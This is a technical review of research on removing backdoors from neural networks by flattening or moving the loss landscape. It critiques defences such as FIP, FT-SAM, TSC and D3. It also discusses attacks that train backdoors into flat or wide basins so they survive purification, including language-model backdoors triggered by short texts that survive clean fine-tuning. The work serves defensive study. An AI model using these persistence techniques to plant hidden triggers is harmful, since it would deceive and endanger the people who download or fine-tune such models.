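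It is also unclear whether the ANP figures come from ANP. Karim and colleagues label the row ANP, but their caption describes it as plain fine-tuning. The accuracies match their ANP results elsewhere. However, their plain fine-tuning results have exactly the same ASR as ANP for three attacks, so some figures may be in the wrong table. Moreover, *BackdoorBench* found that networks generally became sharper after ANP.

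The 2023 paper reports a largest eigenvalue of 2.79 and an ASR of 1.86% for BadNets after natural gradient fine-tuning of the last layer. The 2024 paper reports the same two numbers for FIP, which tunes singular values throughout the network. Two different algorithms are unlikely to agree to three digits on both measures, so it is unclear which one produced them.

Across the eight attacks for which Karim and colleagues report curvature after purification, the rank correlation between the largest eigenvalue and the remaining ASR is 0.64 for FIP and 0.69 for ANP. Taken at face value, these numbers are only modest support for the idea that flatter networks keep less of the backdoor, because each correlation is based on just eight attacks.

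The backdoor could be causing the curvature, though. If the images used to compute the Hessian included triggered ones with their original labels, every triggered image that the network still misclassified would add curvature directly. Any method that removed the backdoor would then lower the measured curvature, even if it didn't seek a flat minimum, and a method that left a little of the backdoor would leave some of this curvature too. Karim and colleagues plotted both quantities during purification for four attacks and took their joint fall as confirmation of the claim, but a joint fall is consistent with either direction of causation.

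The purified networks were also much flatter than the clean network, which never had a backdoor. The clean network's largest eigenvalue was 20.13, seven times that of the BadNets network after FIP. If the backdoor were the only source of extra sharpness, purification should bring the curvature down to about the clean network's level. The much larger drop suggests that fine-tuning on a few hundred images also lowers curvature for some other reason. One possible reason is that the network becomes more confident on those images, which shrinks the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. Measuring a clean network after the same fine-tuning would show how much of the drop is unrelated to backdoors.

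### An attacker who also penalizes curvature

A defence that works by flattening the loss landscape should have trouble removing a backdoor if the model is already in a flat region. Karim and colleagues tested this by adding curvature penalties of several strengths to the attacker's training and then applying FIP. The figures are for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10.

| Strength of attacker's penalty | ASR before FIP | ASR after FIP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
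|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.86% | 92.96% | 89.32% |
| 0.05 | 95.87% | 3.61% | 92.52% | 86.91% |
| 0.1 | 87.74% | 5.37% | 92.26% | 86.14% |
| 0.5 | 76.04% | 6.95% | 91.68% | 85.73% |

At its highest strength, the penalty lowered the attack success rate by 24 points but clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. This is some of the better evidence that flattening the loss landscape removes backdoors, because the experiment deliberately varied the curvature penalty, which affected the backdoor much more than the ordinary task. Karim and colleagues conclude that a smoother model is harder to backdoor.

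Yet the backdoor still works at an ASR of 76.04%, even though the attacker's penalty strength of 0.5 is nominally 500 times the value that FIP uses. A curvature penalty on its own evidently doesn't remove the backdoor. FIP does reduce the ASR of the ordinary BadNets backdoor to below 2%. The obvious difference is that the defender's training set contains no poisoned images, while the attacker's still does, so the network keeps learning the backdoor.

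FIP also worked less well on the networks that the attacker had trained with a penalty. The ASR remaining after FIP rose from 1.86% to 6.95%, even though the backdoor was weaker to begin with, and the loss of clean accuracy grew from 3.6 to about 6 points. FIP still removed most of the backdoor at these penalty strengths.

In this test, Karim and colleagues used one attack with one of the easiest triggers, and reported one figure per setting. They did not report the curvature of the attacker's networks, so readers cannot tell whether the backdoors that FIP removed were in flat regions or only in somewhat less sharp ones. They also did not try purifying these networks without the defender's curvature penalty. If that had worked equally well on a network that was already flat, flattening could not have removed the backdoor.

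## Moving away from the backdoored weights without flattening

SAM and curvature penalties move the weights as well as flattening the loss around them, so the movement alone might explain why they remove backdoors. A backdoor may work only in a limited region around the backdoored weights. If so, any method that leaves this region while keeping the clean loss low will remove the backdoor, whatever the curvature at the end point. Three defences use this idea without aiming for flatness.

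### A curve between two backdoored networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, introduced mode connectivity repair. The defender has two backdoored networks with weights w₁ and w₂ and joins them with the curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. Each training step picks a random t, computes the clean loss of the network φ(t) and adjusts θ, which bends the curve. The two ends stay fixed. Networks along the curve learn to classify ordinary images well, but nothing in the training makes them respond to the trigger. The defender then keeps one network from the curve.

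Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of networks on images, 10% of which had a patch added. They usually chose a network near one end of the curve, at t = 0.1 or 0.2, because clean accuracy tends to be lowest in the middle. The table compares these networks with fine-tuned ones. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Network and dataset | Clean images | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, curve | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, curve |
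|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 84% | 88% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 46% | 63% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20% | 2.3% | 83% | 77% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 63% | 4.3% | 89% | 89% |

With VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning also removed the backdoor, but the curve gave higher clean accuracy. In the two ResNet examples, the curve lowered the ASR much further than fine-tuning did, but in one of them it lost six points of accuracy.

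Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a random move would remove the backdoor, by adding Gaussian noise to each weight with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two networks in that weight. The noisy VGG networks had an ASR of 97% or 91%, depending on the starting network, and a clean accuracy of only 21% or 24%. This is weak evidence that distance alone doesn't remove a backdoor, because the noise was very large. Its typical length equals the distance from w₁ to w₂. If θ lay midway between them, the network at t = 0.1 would be only a tenth of that distance from w₁.

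The high ASR of the noisy networks is also hard to interpret. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was 95% with a clean accuracy of 12%, or 97% with a clean accuracy of 10%. A broken network that assigned every image to the target class would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. A better control would use noise of the same length as the move along the curve and report how many clean images the network assigns to the target class.

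### Leaving through a permuted copy

A defender usually has only one backdoored network. Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of it and joining the two with a curve through weight space. But if the fine-tuned copy is still in the region where the backdoor works, the whole curve may lie in that region. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), Peng, Yang and colleagues plotted such a curve for the SSBA attack and found that the backdoor loss stayed low along it.

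Their solution relies on the fact that the neurons in a hidden layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged on every input but can move the network far away in weight space.

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons. One responds to frogs and raises the "frog" score, and the other responds to the trigger and raises the "airplane" score. Swapping them gives a second network that behaves identically. At the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks, both neurons respond equally to frogs and to the trigger, and both raise the two scores equally. The scores are always tied, so the network has lost both the backdoor and the ability to recognize frogs. Training a curved path between the two networks on clean images can restore frog recognition without restoring the backdoor.

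Peng and colleagues' method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), starts with a copy of the backdoored network. In the first stage, they reorder the copy's neurons so that its activations on clean images match the original's as poorly as possible. They then train a curve between the original and the copy on clean images and take the network at t = 0.4 on the curve. This network has a high backdoor loss, but its clean loss has risen too. In the second stage, they reorder its neurons to match the original as closely as possible, train a second curve between the two, and again take the network at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy. One round often isn't enough, so they run three, with brief fine-tuning after each.

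The supporting theorem gives an upper bound on the average loss along a curve, and this bound is higher when the neurons at the two ends match poorly. A higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss, and the result applies to both clean and triggered images. The argument that clean training repairs only the clean task therefore depends on the experiments.

Permutation is also a problem for the distance explanation. The reordered copy is far from the original in weight space but has exactly the same ASR, and its Hessian has the same eigenvalues because reordering only relabels the weights. Moving the weights a long way therefore can't remove a backdoor unless it also changes the function the network computes. Similarly, rescaling can make a network flatter without affecting its backdoor.

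Peng and colleagues compared TSC with FT-SAM and with mode connectivity repair, which here joins the backdoored network to a fine-tuned copy. Each method used clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The averages below cover eight standard attacks, except that the CIFAR-10 row with 1% poison leaves out WaNet, which failed to plant a working backdoor in that setting. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

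| Dataset and poison rate | Measure | No defence | Mode connectivity repair | FT-SAM | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | ASR | 96.5% | 44.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| | Clean accuracy | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | ASR | 81.1% | 72.8% | 21.7% | 7.7% |
| | Clean accuracy | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet100, 1% | ASR | 82.0% | 80.4% | 38.1% | 3.6% |
| | Clean accuracy | 82.9% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 78.7% |

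Mode connectivity repair left an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.01% for the BadNets patch at a 10% poison rate, but 97.87% for Blended. The good results from 2020 were for a patch, one of the easier triggers to remove.

TSC and FT-SAM are about equally effective on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate. At 1%, and especially on ImageNet100, TSC removes much more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy more. Part of this gap may arise because Peng and colleagues ran FT-SAM with a radius of 0.2, a tenth of what Zhu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Too small a radius can leave part of a backdoor in place.

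TSC also needs about six times as many gradient computations as FT-SAM. It ran three rounds of two curves at 200 epochs per curve, or 1,200 epochs in total, while FT-SAM ran for 100 epochs with two gradients per update. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the two methods lowered accuracy by similar amounts, from 93.12% to 91.12% with TSC and 91.32% with FT-SAM.

Unlike most purification methods, TSC does not need labels, because the defender can train the curves with the network's original training objective. Peng and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that links images with text. When CLIP classified CIFAR-10 images without further training, TSC cut the ASR from 99.39% to 1.28%, but accuracy fell from 69.95% to 41.59%. They suspect that the purification images were too different from those in CIFAR-10.

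### Pushing the weights away directly

Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, first computed the losses along the straight line from a backdoored network (t = 0) through its fine-tuned version (t = 1) and on to t = 2. For three of four attacks, the backdoor loss stayed low up to t = 1. Beyond that point it rose substantially and the ASR fell, while the clean loss changed little. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

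This result depends on the fine-tuning settings. For the line experiment, Wei and colleagues tested three attacks, including Input-aware, and fine-tuned on all the available clean images. In their main comparison, plain fine-tuning on 5% of the data already cut Input-aware's ASR to 1.72%.

They explain the rise with a second-order approximation around the backdoored weights. If those weights are a minimum of the backdoor loss, then

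rise in backdoor loss ≈ (t²/2) × dᵀHd

where d is the change made by fine-tuning and H is the Hessian of the backdoor loss at the start. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise. Curvature is still part of this account, because a sharper backdoor loss needs a shorter move. But the relevant curvature is that of the backdoor loss at the starting point, whereas FT-SAM and FIP try to reduce the curvature of the clean loss at the end point.

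Distance-driven detoxification, or D3, looks for the most distant weights that still work on clean data:

maximize the distance from θ to θ₀, subject to clean loss ≤ ε

Here θ₀ is the backdoored network. In practice, D3 minimizes

−‖θₛ − θ₀,ₛ‖ + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε)

where the subscript s marks the selected weights whose distance counts, normally those in the final layer. Wei and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and λ to 10. While the clean loss is below 0.1, only the distance term moves the weights. Above 0.1, the second term pulls the clean loss back down. After each update, D3 rescales the selected weights to their original norm, so that it can't gain distance merely by enlarging them.

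In the two-weight example, with ε = 0.1 and no constraint on the norm, the farthest allowed point from (0, 1) is about (0, −4.5). The limit on clean loss prevents large moves along a, where that loss is steep, but allows them along b, where the loss is nearly flat and the backdoor lies. Maximizing distance under this limit therefore favours directions that matter little to the clean task.

Wei and colleagues tested D3 on seven CIFAR-10 attacks at a 10% poison rate, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

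| Method | Average ASR | ASR, Blended | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.91% | 99.92% | 91.04% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.86% | 96.11% | 92.09% |
| FT-SAM | 3.91% | 11.61% | 92.46% |
| D3 | 0.46% | 0.22% | 91.93% |

D3 gave a lower average ASR than FT-SAM, but its average clean accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Its ASR was also below the roughly 0.9% that ordinary mistakes would produce in a clean network of the same accuracy. Some triggers may still affect the purified networks by making them less likely to assign images to the target class.

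With 1% of the training data, D3 reduced the ASR to 2.31% for BadNets and 2.86% for Blended, but the accuracy of the BadNets network fell from 91.32% to 88.57%. With 2,500 artificially generated images instead of real ones, the ASR was 1.11% for BadNets and 0.20% for Blended.

Varying λ gives more direct evidence that the push away from the starting weights matters. A higher λ makes the clean loss count for more, which weakens the push. For the Blended attack, raising λ from 10 to 40 increased the attack success rate from 0.22% to 23.36%, while clean accuracy rose only from 92.29% to 92.78%.

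The supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* also compares the methods on a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, using 10% clean data. On the Blended attack, the ASR was 4.48% after D3 and 12.35% after FT-SAM, but FT-SAM kept 1.7 points more accuracy. D3 also takes less computation than FT-SAM, since calculating the distance adds little to ordinary fine-tuning.

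Whether distance itself removes the backdoor is less clear. The final layer of PreActResNet18 has only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. With their norm fixed, moving them farther away means rotating them, and the earlier layers then have to produce different features to keep the clean loss low. Relearning those features may be what removes the backdoor. However, the backdoor can disappear even with the norm fixed, so removing it does not require an overall shrinking of the final layer's weights. This rules out one explanation proposed for FT-SAM, at least for that layer.

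### Separating distance from flatness

None of the three papers measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights after purification. Zhao and colleagues compute Hessian eigenvalues only with respect to the input image, in a separate study of small image changes that fool a network. Wei and colleagues use the Hessian in their approximation but don't compute it. Peng and colleagues plot two-dimensional slices of the loss.

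The purified networks could therefore be flat. Training a curve lowers the clean loss at many neighbouring points, which favours regions that are flat at least along the curve. D3 may instead end in a sharper region, because it can stop with a clean loss near 0.1, where the network is less confident and the cross-entropy loss may curve more than at a loss near zero. FT-SAM moves the weights farther than ordinary fine-tuning does, so its success could come from that distance rather than from flatness. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests whether backdoors return after path-aware minimization, another method based on moving away from the backdoored weights.

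A first test that takes little compute would be to calculate the clean Hessian at several points between t = 1 and t = 2 on the line Wei and colleagues studied. If the ASR fell while the curvature stayed the same or rose, removing the backdoor would not require a flatter minimum.

A fuller experiment would control distance and curvature separately. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one backdoored network on clean data, rescaling the total change in the weights to a fixed length after each update. They would reward curvature in some copies and penalize it in others. If flatness removes the backdoor, the flatter copies should have a lower ASR at the same distance. In a second experiment, they would vary the distance and adjust the curvature term until all copies had about the same largest eigenvalue and trace. If distance removes the backdoor, the copies farther from the original weights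 should have a lower ASR.

Both experiments need copies with similar clean loss and confidence, because greater confidence alone lowers the measured curvature. Researchers should also match the order of the neurons and the scale of the layers before measuring distance. Otherwise, a permuted or rescaled copy would count as distant even though it computes the same function.

Whether moving the weights removes a backdoor may depend on the direction of the move, rather than on its distance or the curvature. In the two-weight example, moving b by 0.5 breaks the backdoor, while moving a by the same distance leaves it intact, and neither move changes the clean Hessian.

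*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text. Backdoored and clean fine-tuning change the weights in mostly similar directions, but a few directions in the backdoored change are nearly perpendicular to the clean change and carry the backdoor. Deleting those directions with a single projection removes the backdoor. To test whether moving away from the backdoored weights can remove a backdoor without flattening, researchers could add copies of the model moved the same distance in random directions and in directions that raise the backdoor loss, then compare their attack success rates (ASRs) at equal curvature.

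## Image-classifier backdoors trained to lie in flat regions

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to train backdoored networks to lie in flat regions. The backdoors worked at full strength, which suggests that they don't need sharp minima. FT-SAM, a defense that fine-tunes the network with the same kind of optimizer, then failed to remove them.

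The paper treats purification as a problem of forgetting. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new data that doesn't require it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the field of continual learning tries to prevent it. On this view, clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor because clean images never activate it, and a network trained to retain old skills might keep its backdoor.

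### Four versions of one backdoor

The main comparison covers four ResNet-18 networks that Pham and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch. They trained the first normally on poisoned data. For the second, they used SAM to look for a flat minimum of the mixed loss ("flat only"). They trained the third to keep its backdoor through later training on clean images, without looking for flatness ("retention only"), and the fourth in both ways. They then applied the same defences to each network, using clean images equal to 5% of the training set. One defence, NAD, trains the network to imitate a cleaner copy of itself. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) they reported.

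| Training | Before defence | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.64% | 14.08% | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.50% |
| Flat only | 100% | 28.60% | 3.14% | 0.72% | 99.99% |
| Retention only | 99.99% | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% |
| Flat and retention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The flat-only network had a fully working backdoor, and its clean accuracy of 90.20% was only 1.3 points below that of the ordinary network. If SAM did flatten the network, a backdoored network doesn't have to be in a sharp minimum. Ordinary training on poisoned data could still lead to sharp minima, as Karim and colleagues claim. But the result is evidence that looking for a flat minimum isn't enough to remove a backdoor, because FT-SAM looked for one and left the ASR at 99.99%.

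Plain fine-tuning at the higher learning rate cut the same network's ASR to 3.14%. After retention training, by contrast, the backdoor partly survived plain fine-tuning but not FT-SAM. Different learning rates can't explain this reversal, because plain fine-tuning at FT-SAM's rate of 0.005 left an ASR of 28.60% in the flat-only network and 96.31% in the retention-only one.

Flatness alone was therefore enough for the backdoor to survive FT-SAM, the flattening defence, but not plain fine-tuning. This is probably because FT-SAM had little left to change. It updates the weights using the gradient at a nearby point where the clean loss is higher. Training with SAM makes that gradient small for the mixed loss, nine tenths of which is clean loss. Plain fine-tuning uses the gradient at the current weights, and SAM doesn't drive that gradient to zero. The clean accuracies fit this explanation. FT-SAM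 barely changed the flat-only network's accuracy, from 90.20% to 90.49%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 87.59% at the lower learning rate and 88.22% at the higher one. Measuring how far each defence moved the weights would test the explanation.

Small weights, rather than a flat minimum, might protect the backdoor. Pham and colleagues explain why FT-SAM works on the retention-only network by citing Zhu and colleagues' explanation that it shrinks the weight norms of backdoor-related neurons. If training with SAM had already kept those norms small, FT-SAM would have had nothing to shrink, and the backdoor would have survived whether or not the minimum was flat. Pham and colleagues don't report the norms.

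The flat-only result also comes from one network with one trigger. Its starting accuracy and ASR match those the paper reports for a network trained without SAM, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Four versions of retention training, each tried with and without flat training, give better evidence that flatness protects a backdoor from FT-SAM. The BadNets ASR stayed at 100% in all eight cases with flat training, whereas without it FT-SAM cut the ASR to between 2.84% and 13.60% on CIFAR-10 and to between 0.25% and 16.50% on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset.

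### Other triggers and datasets

Combining flat and retention training also worked with the Blended, SIG and input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10. No defence brought the ASR below 95.98% there, or below 98.53% on GTSRB. Lowering the poison rate from 10% to 1% made almost no difference for BadNets, which kept an ASR of at least 99.80% on both datasets. The trigger also survived in other architectures, although the ASR for SIG fell to 88.77% in ResNet-20, a much smaller network. Pham and colleagues also pruned filters in the last layers, and networks trained with both methods generally resisted this better than ordinary ones.

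Backdoors persisted less well on ImageNet-10, which has about 10,000 training images from ten ImageNet classes, resized to 64 × 64 pixels. These are the ASRs for networks with both kinds of training, using the same version of retention training as in the first table.

| Trigger | Before defence | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
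| BadNets | 100% | 99.83% | 76.54% | 74.03% | 86.28% |
| Blended | 97.35% | 81.67% | 74.06% | 73.42% | 46.79% |
| SIG | 99.83% | 97.56% | 76.79% | 57.74% | 88.29% |

FT-SAM more than halved the attack success rate of the Blended backdoor, so training a backdoor to lie in a flat region doesn't always protect it from FT-SAM. In the other cases, the backdoors kept most of their strength.

The comparison with ordinary training is hard to interpret here because the defences badly damaged the ordinary networks, and a defence that makes most of a network's predictions wrong will usually disrupt its backdoor too. FT-SAM lowered the ASR of the ordinary BadNets network to 6.79%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 89.65% to 37.08%. In the network with both kinds of training, clean accuracy fell only from 89.15% to 83.62%. Comparing the ASRs at equal clean accuracy would show how much of the difference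 comes from the backdoor's resistance to the defence.

### The line to the fine-tuned network

To see why the backdoor survived, Pham and colleagues computed the losses along the straight line from each backdoored BadNets network to its fine-tuned version. For the ordinary network, clean loss and clean accuracy stayed level along the line, while the backdoor loss gradually rose and the ASR fell to nearly zero. For the network that had flat and retention training, the backdoor loss stayed low and the ASR stayed high along the whole line. The results were similar on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

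Fine-tuning evidently moved the ordinary network out of the region where its backdoor worked but left the other network inside its own. Either the other network's region was wider, or fine-tuning moved its weights a shorter distance. The plots don't show which, because they draw every line at the same width regardless of its length in weight space.

The backdoor seems to survive fine-tuning at least partly because the weights move less. On both datasets, the gradient norm early in fine-tuning was substantially smaller in the network with both kinds of training than in the ordinary one. Fine-tuning for up to 200 epochs, instead of the usual 50, still left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, but even a long run may not move the weights far if the gradients stay small.

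An argument in the paper's appendix combines distance and curvature in one bound:

rise in loss ≤ (λ/2) × d²

where λ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the backdoored weights and d is the distance that fine-tuning moves them. If λ is 1, a move of length 0.5 could raise the loss by at most 0.125. A flat region therefore tolerates a longer move, and small gradients make the move shorter.

This is a reasonable account of how a backdoor could survive, but Pham and colleagues assume its main premise, that λ is close to zero, because they trained with SAM. They report no Hessian eigenvalues or traces. The bound is also only a second-order approximation, and it leaves out the slope at the starting weights, which may not be zero after retention training.

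Moreover, the appendix computes what it calls the backdoor loss on a mix of clean and triggered images. At a poison rate of 10%, this mixed loss could rise by 0.125 because the loss on triggered images rose by 1.25 while the loss on clean images stayed the same. A flat mixed loss therefore limits the curvature of the loss on triggered images, but ten times less tightly than it limits the curvature of the mixed loss.

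The plots and gradient norms compare ordinary training only with the combination of flat and retention training, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from flatness. Plotting the flat-only network's path under FT-SAM and under plain fine-tuning would be more informative, since its backdoor survived only one of them.

### How hard the defences pushed

Pham and colleagues may have tested the defences at learning rates that were too low. Fine-tuning at the higher rate lowered the clean accuracy of the network with both kinds of training by only 0.4 points, from 92.09% to 91.68%, compared with 2.9 points for the ordinary network. A defender could have used the larger steps that worked better in Wu and Wang's tests without losing too much accuracy, but Pham and colleagues didn't go above a learning rate of 0.01, and they ran FT-SAM only at 0.005.

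Their version of FT-SAM was also mild because it used a radius of 0.05, a tenth of what Zhu and colleagues used for ordinary SAM. A network that is flat within a small radius may not be flat within a larger one. Even in networks trained the ordinary way, this version left the Blended backdoor with an ASR of 33.13% in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 85.86% in ResNet-20 on GTSRB. The experiments therefore show that flat training defeats a weak form of FT-SAM, but a stronger form might do better.

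Such results can vary considerably with the set-up, as Xu and colleagues found for plain fine-tuning. The four networks in the main comparison share a set-up, so the differences between them are more reliable than any single result.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the attacker to control the whole training process. Someone who can only add poisoned images to another person's dataset can't choose the optimizer. The threat matters more to people who download a finished model or pay someone else to train one, and Pham and colleagues advise them to use reputable providers or take part in the training. The experiments cover only convolutional networks and small images, so they don't show how flat backdoors behave in transformers or on the full ImageNet dataset.

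### Why another test went the other way

Pham and colleagues found that training the backdoored model to lie in a flat region left the backdoor intact and protected it from FT-SAM. Karim and colleagues seemed to find the opposite when they added a curvature penalty to the attacker's training. The penalty weakened the BadNets backdoor, and their own method, FIP, still removed most of what was left.

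The second half of the disagreement largely disappears when similar defences are compared. Most of FIP's effect comes from clean fine-tuning rather than its curvature penalty, so its closest match is plain fine-tuning of the flat-only network, which also removed most of the backdoor. Flat training made removal slightly harder in both experiments, raising the ASR left after FIP by about five percentage points and the ASR left after plain fine-tuning at the higher learning rate by just over one. Karim and colleagues did not run FT-SAM on their flat-trained networks or add retention training, the two conditions in which Pham and colleagues found that the backdoor strongly persisted.

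The choice of labels could explain why only one of the two kinds of flat training weakened the backdoor. Pham and colleagues flattened a loss that scores triggered images against the attacker's label. This loss stays low at nearby weights only if the backdoor still works after small weight changes, so flattening it favours a robust backdoor.

Karim and colleagues measure curvature using triggered images with their correct labels, and weakening the model's response to the trigger may be the easiest way to reduce that curvature. If the attacker's penalty used the same labels, the penalty worked against the backdoor. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper doesn't specify which images and labels the penalty used.

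Researchers could test this explanation by training two networks from the same starting weights, with the same poisoned data and optimizer, and penalizing the curvature of a different loss in each. One penalty would use the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, and the other would use the loss on triggered images with the correct label. If the explanation is right, the first network should keep a strong backdoor and the second should have a weaker one, even if their losses on clean images are equally flat.

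### Defences published since

Recent defence papers often test many triggers but no networks trained for flatness. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) compares its method with FT-SAM on six standard triggers and three based on visible features such as sunglasses or tattoos. For the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM left an ASR of 49.67%, while the new method left 4.87% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.06% to 86.11%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests ten attacks, four of them clean-label, but none that trains the network for flatness. Testing many triggers doesn't fill this gap, because an attacker can combine the same trigger with very different ways of training the network.

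*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* offers the most relevant idea. It also treats backdoors as a continual-learning problem, and argues that training meant to erase a backdoor should resemble the backdoor task as closely as possible and interfere with the clean task as little as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data does neither, so the proposed defence searches for changes to clean images that act like the unknown trigger, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly.

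Such a defence might work on a flat backdoor. Retention training makes the gradient small on clean images, but a network that responds to the trigger will still have a large error on triggered images when they are given their correct labels. If the search finds a good enough substitute for the trigger, fine-tuning gets a strong signal to change the backdoor, however flat the clean loss is. The paper's comparison of ten attacks doesn't include networks trained for flatness, so it doesn't test this prediction.

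D3, the distance-driven defence of Wei and colleagues, would be another useful test because it keeps pushing the weights away from their starting point even when the clean gradient is close to zero. If D3 removed the backdoor from a network with flat and retention training, small gradients would be the main obstacle to removing it by ordinary fine-tuning. If the backdoor survived after D3 had moved the weights far enough to change the network's features, it would have to work across a wide region of weight space.

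## Narrow and wide backdoor basins in language models

People who download a language model often fine-tune it for their own task, which can accidentally remove a backdoor. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* that ordinary poisoning often leaves a model in a narrow, sharp basin of the backdoor loss, the region of weight space where the backdoor works. This sharpness makes the backdoor easier to remove, because even a modest change to the weights takes the model out of the basin.

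### Mapping the backdoor basin

The experiments used three small open models, two Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The triggers were short texts, such as a proverb or a single word, and the backdoored model responded to them with an insult or a refusal to help. Zhao, Xie and colleagues changed the weights by controlled amounts along two perpendicular directions and computed the loss at each point. The loss was low and the attack success rate (ASR) was high only in a small area around the trained weights.

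They also trained the models with supervised fine-tuning, which uses prompts paired with good answers. The data contained no triggers and covered film review sentiment, school mathematics problems and general instructions. This often moved a model out of the basin, and its backdoor soon failed.

This result shows that the backdoor loss is sharp, but the clean loss could be flat across the whole map. The conference slides for *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* define the backdoor objective on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, so some of the measured rise may come from clean text. However, ASR also drops outside the basin, and it depends only on triggered inputs. The map doesn't test Karim and colleagues' claim that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones, since that requires the same measurements around a clean model.

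Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, so a basin with a hundredth of the curvature is ten times as wide. Whatever the basin's width, fine-tuning has to move the weights in a direction that affects the backdoor to remove it. It may hardly move them that way when the model already fits the clean data, as an image classifier usually does during purification. A chat model being fine-tuned on mathematics problems may not solve them well yet, so the gradients can be larger and the weights can drift farther. A backdoor that disappears when a user adapts a model to a new task might therefore survive a defender's fine-tuning on familiar data.

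Zhao, Xie and colleagues then tested backdoors that they had given wider, smoother basins. These kept a high ASR after clean fine-tuning across all three models and all three tasks, and the models stayed competitive on ordinary inputs. This supports the geometric explanation better than the maps do, because the researchers deliberately changed the width of the basin and persistence changed with it. It also agrees with Pham and colleagues' findings on flat backdoors in image classifiers. However, training for a wide basin could also change the size of the weights or make the model more confident in the attacker's output, and either might help a backdoor last.

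Whether flattening helps the defender or the attacker thus depends on which loss becomes flatter. A flatter backdoor loss protects the backdoor, because a wider basin is harder for the optimizer to leave. Flattening the clean loss might accompany the backdoor's removal, but only if the optimizer leaves that basin.

### Random directions and worst-case directions

A map over two directions leaves out almost all of a space with a billion dimensions, so the choice of directions matters. In *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of language models in random directions and in the most damaging directions they could find. Under random changes, a model performed almost identically within a region around its trained weights, and its abilities collapsed outside it. This region was wider in larger models. Along the most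 damaging directions, the landscape was consistently sharp.

Chen and colleagues describe pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, as creating a basin for basic capabilities. Later fine-tuning creates basins inside it for specific capabilities, such as mathematics, coding and safety. They argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve earlier capabilities as long as it stays inside the basin. In their account, adversarial fine-tuning degrades a model quickly because it moves along nearly the worst directions.

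Random directions look flat because they have almost no component along any one sharp direction. In a model with N weights, a random step of length one typically moves the weights about 1/√N along any given direction. That is about 0.0003 in ResNet-18 and 0.00002 in a language model with 1.7 billion weights.

Suppose a backdoor in either model fails once the weights have moved 0.1 along a single sensitive direction. A random step would have to be about 330 long to break it in ResNet-18 and about 4,100 long in the language model. The larger model looks more tolerant by this measure, even though its sensitive direction is equally sharp. The typical change in each weight is 0.1 in both cases, so a comparison of basin widths across model sizes also depends on whether steps are measured by total length or by change per weight.

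Slices along random directions are therefore even more misleading in larger models than in image classifiers, where they can already hide a backdoor's fragility. If a backdoor's basin looks narrow even along random directions, its loss must curve in very many directions or extremely steeply in a few. Zhao, Xie and colleagues describe backdoor behaviour as typically concentrated in a small, highly sensitive part of weight space. Plotting the backdoor loss along the fine-tuning path would show more directly whether training crosses that part.

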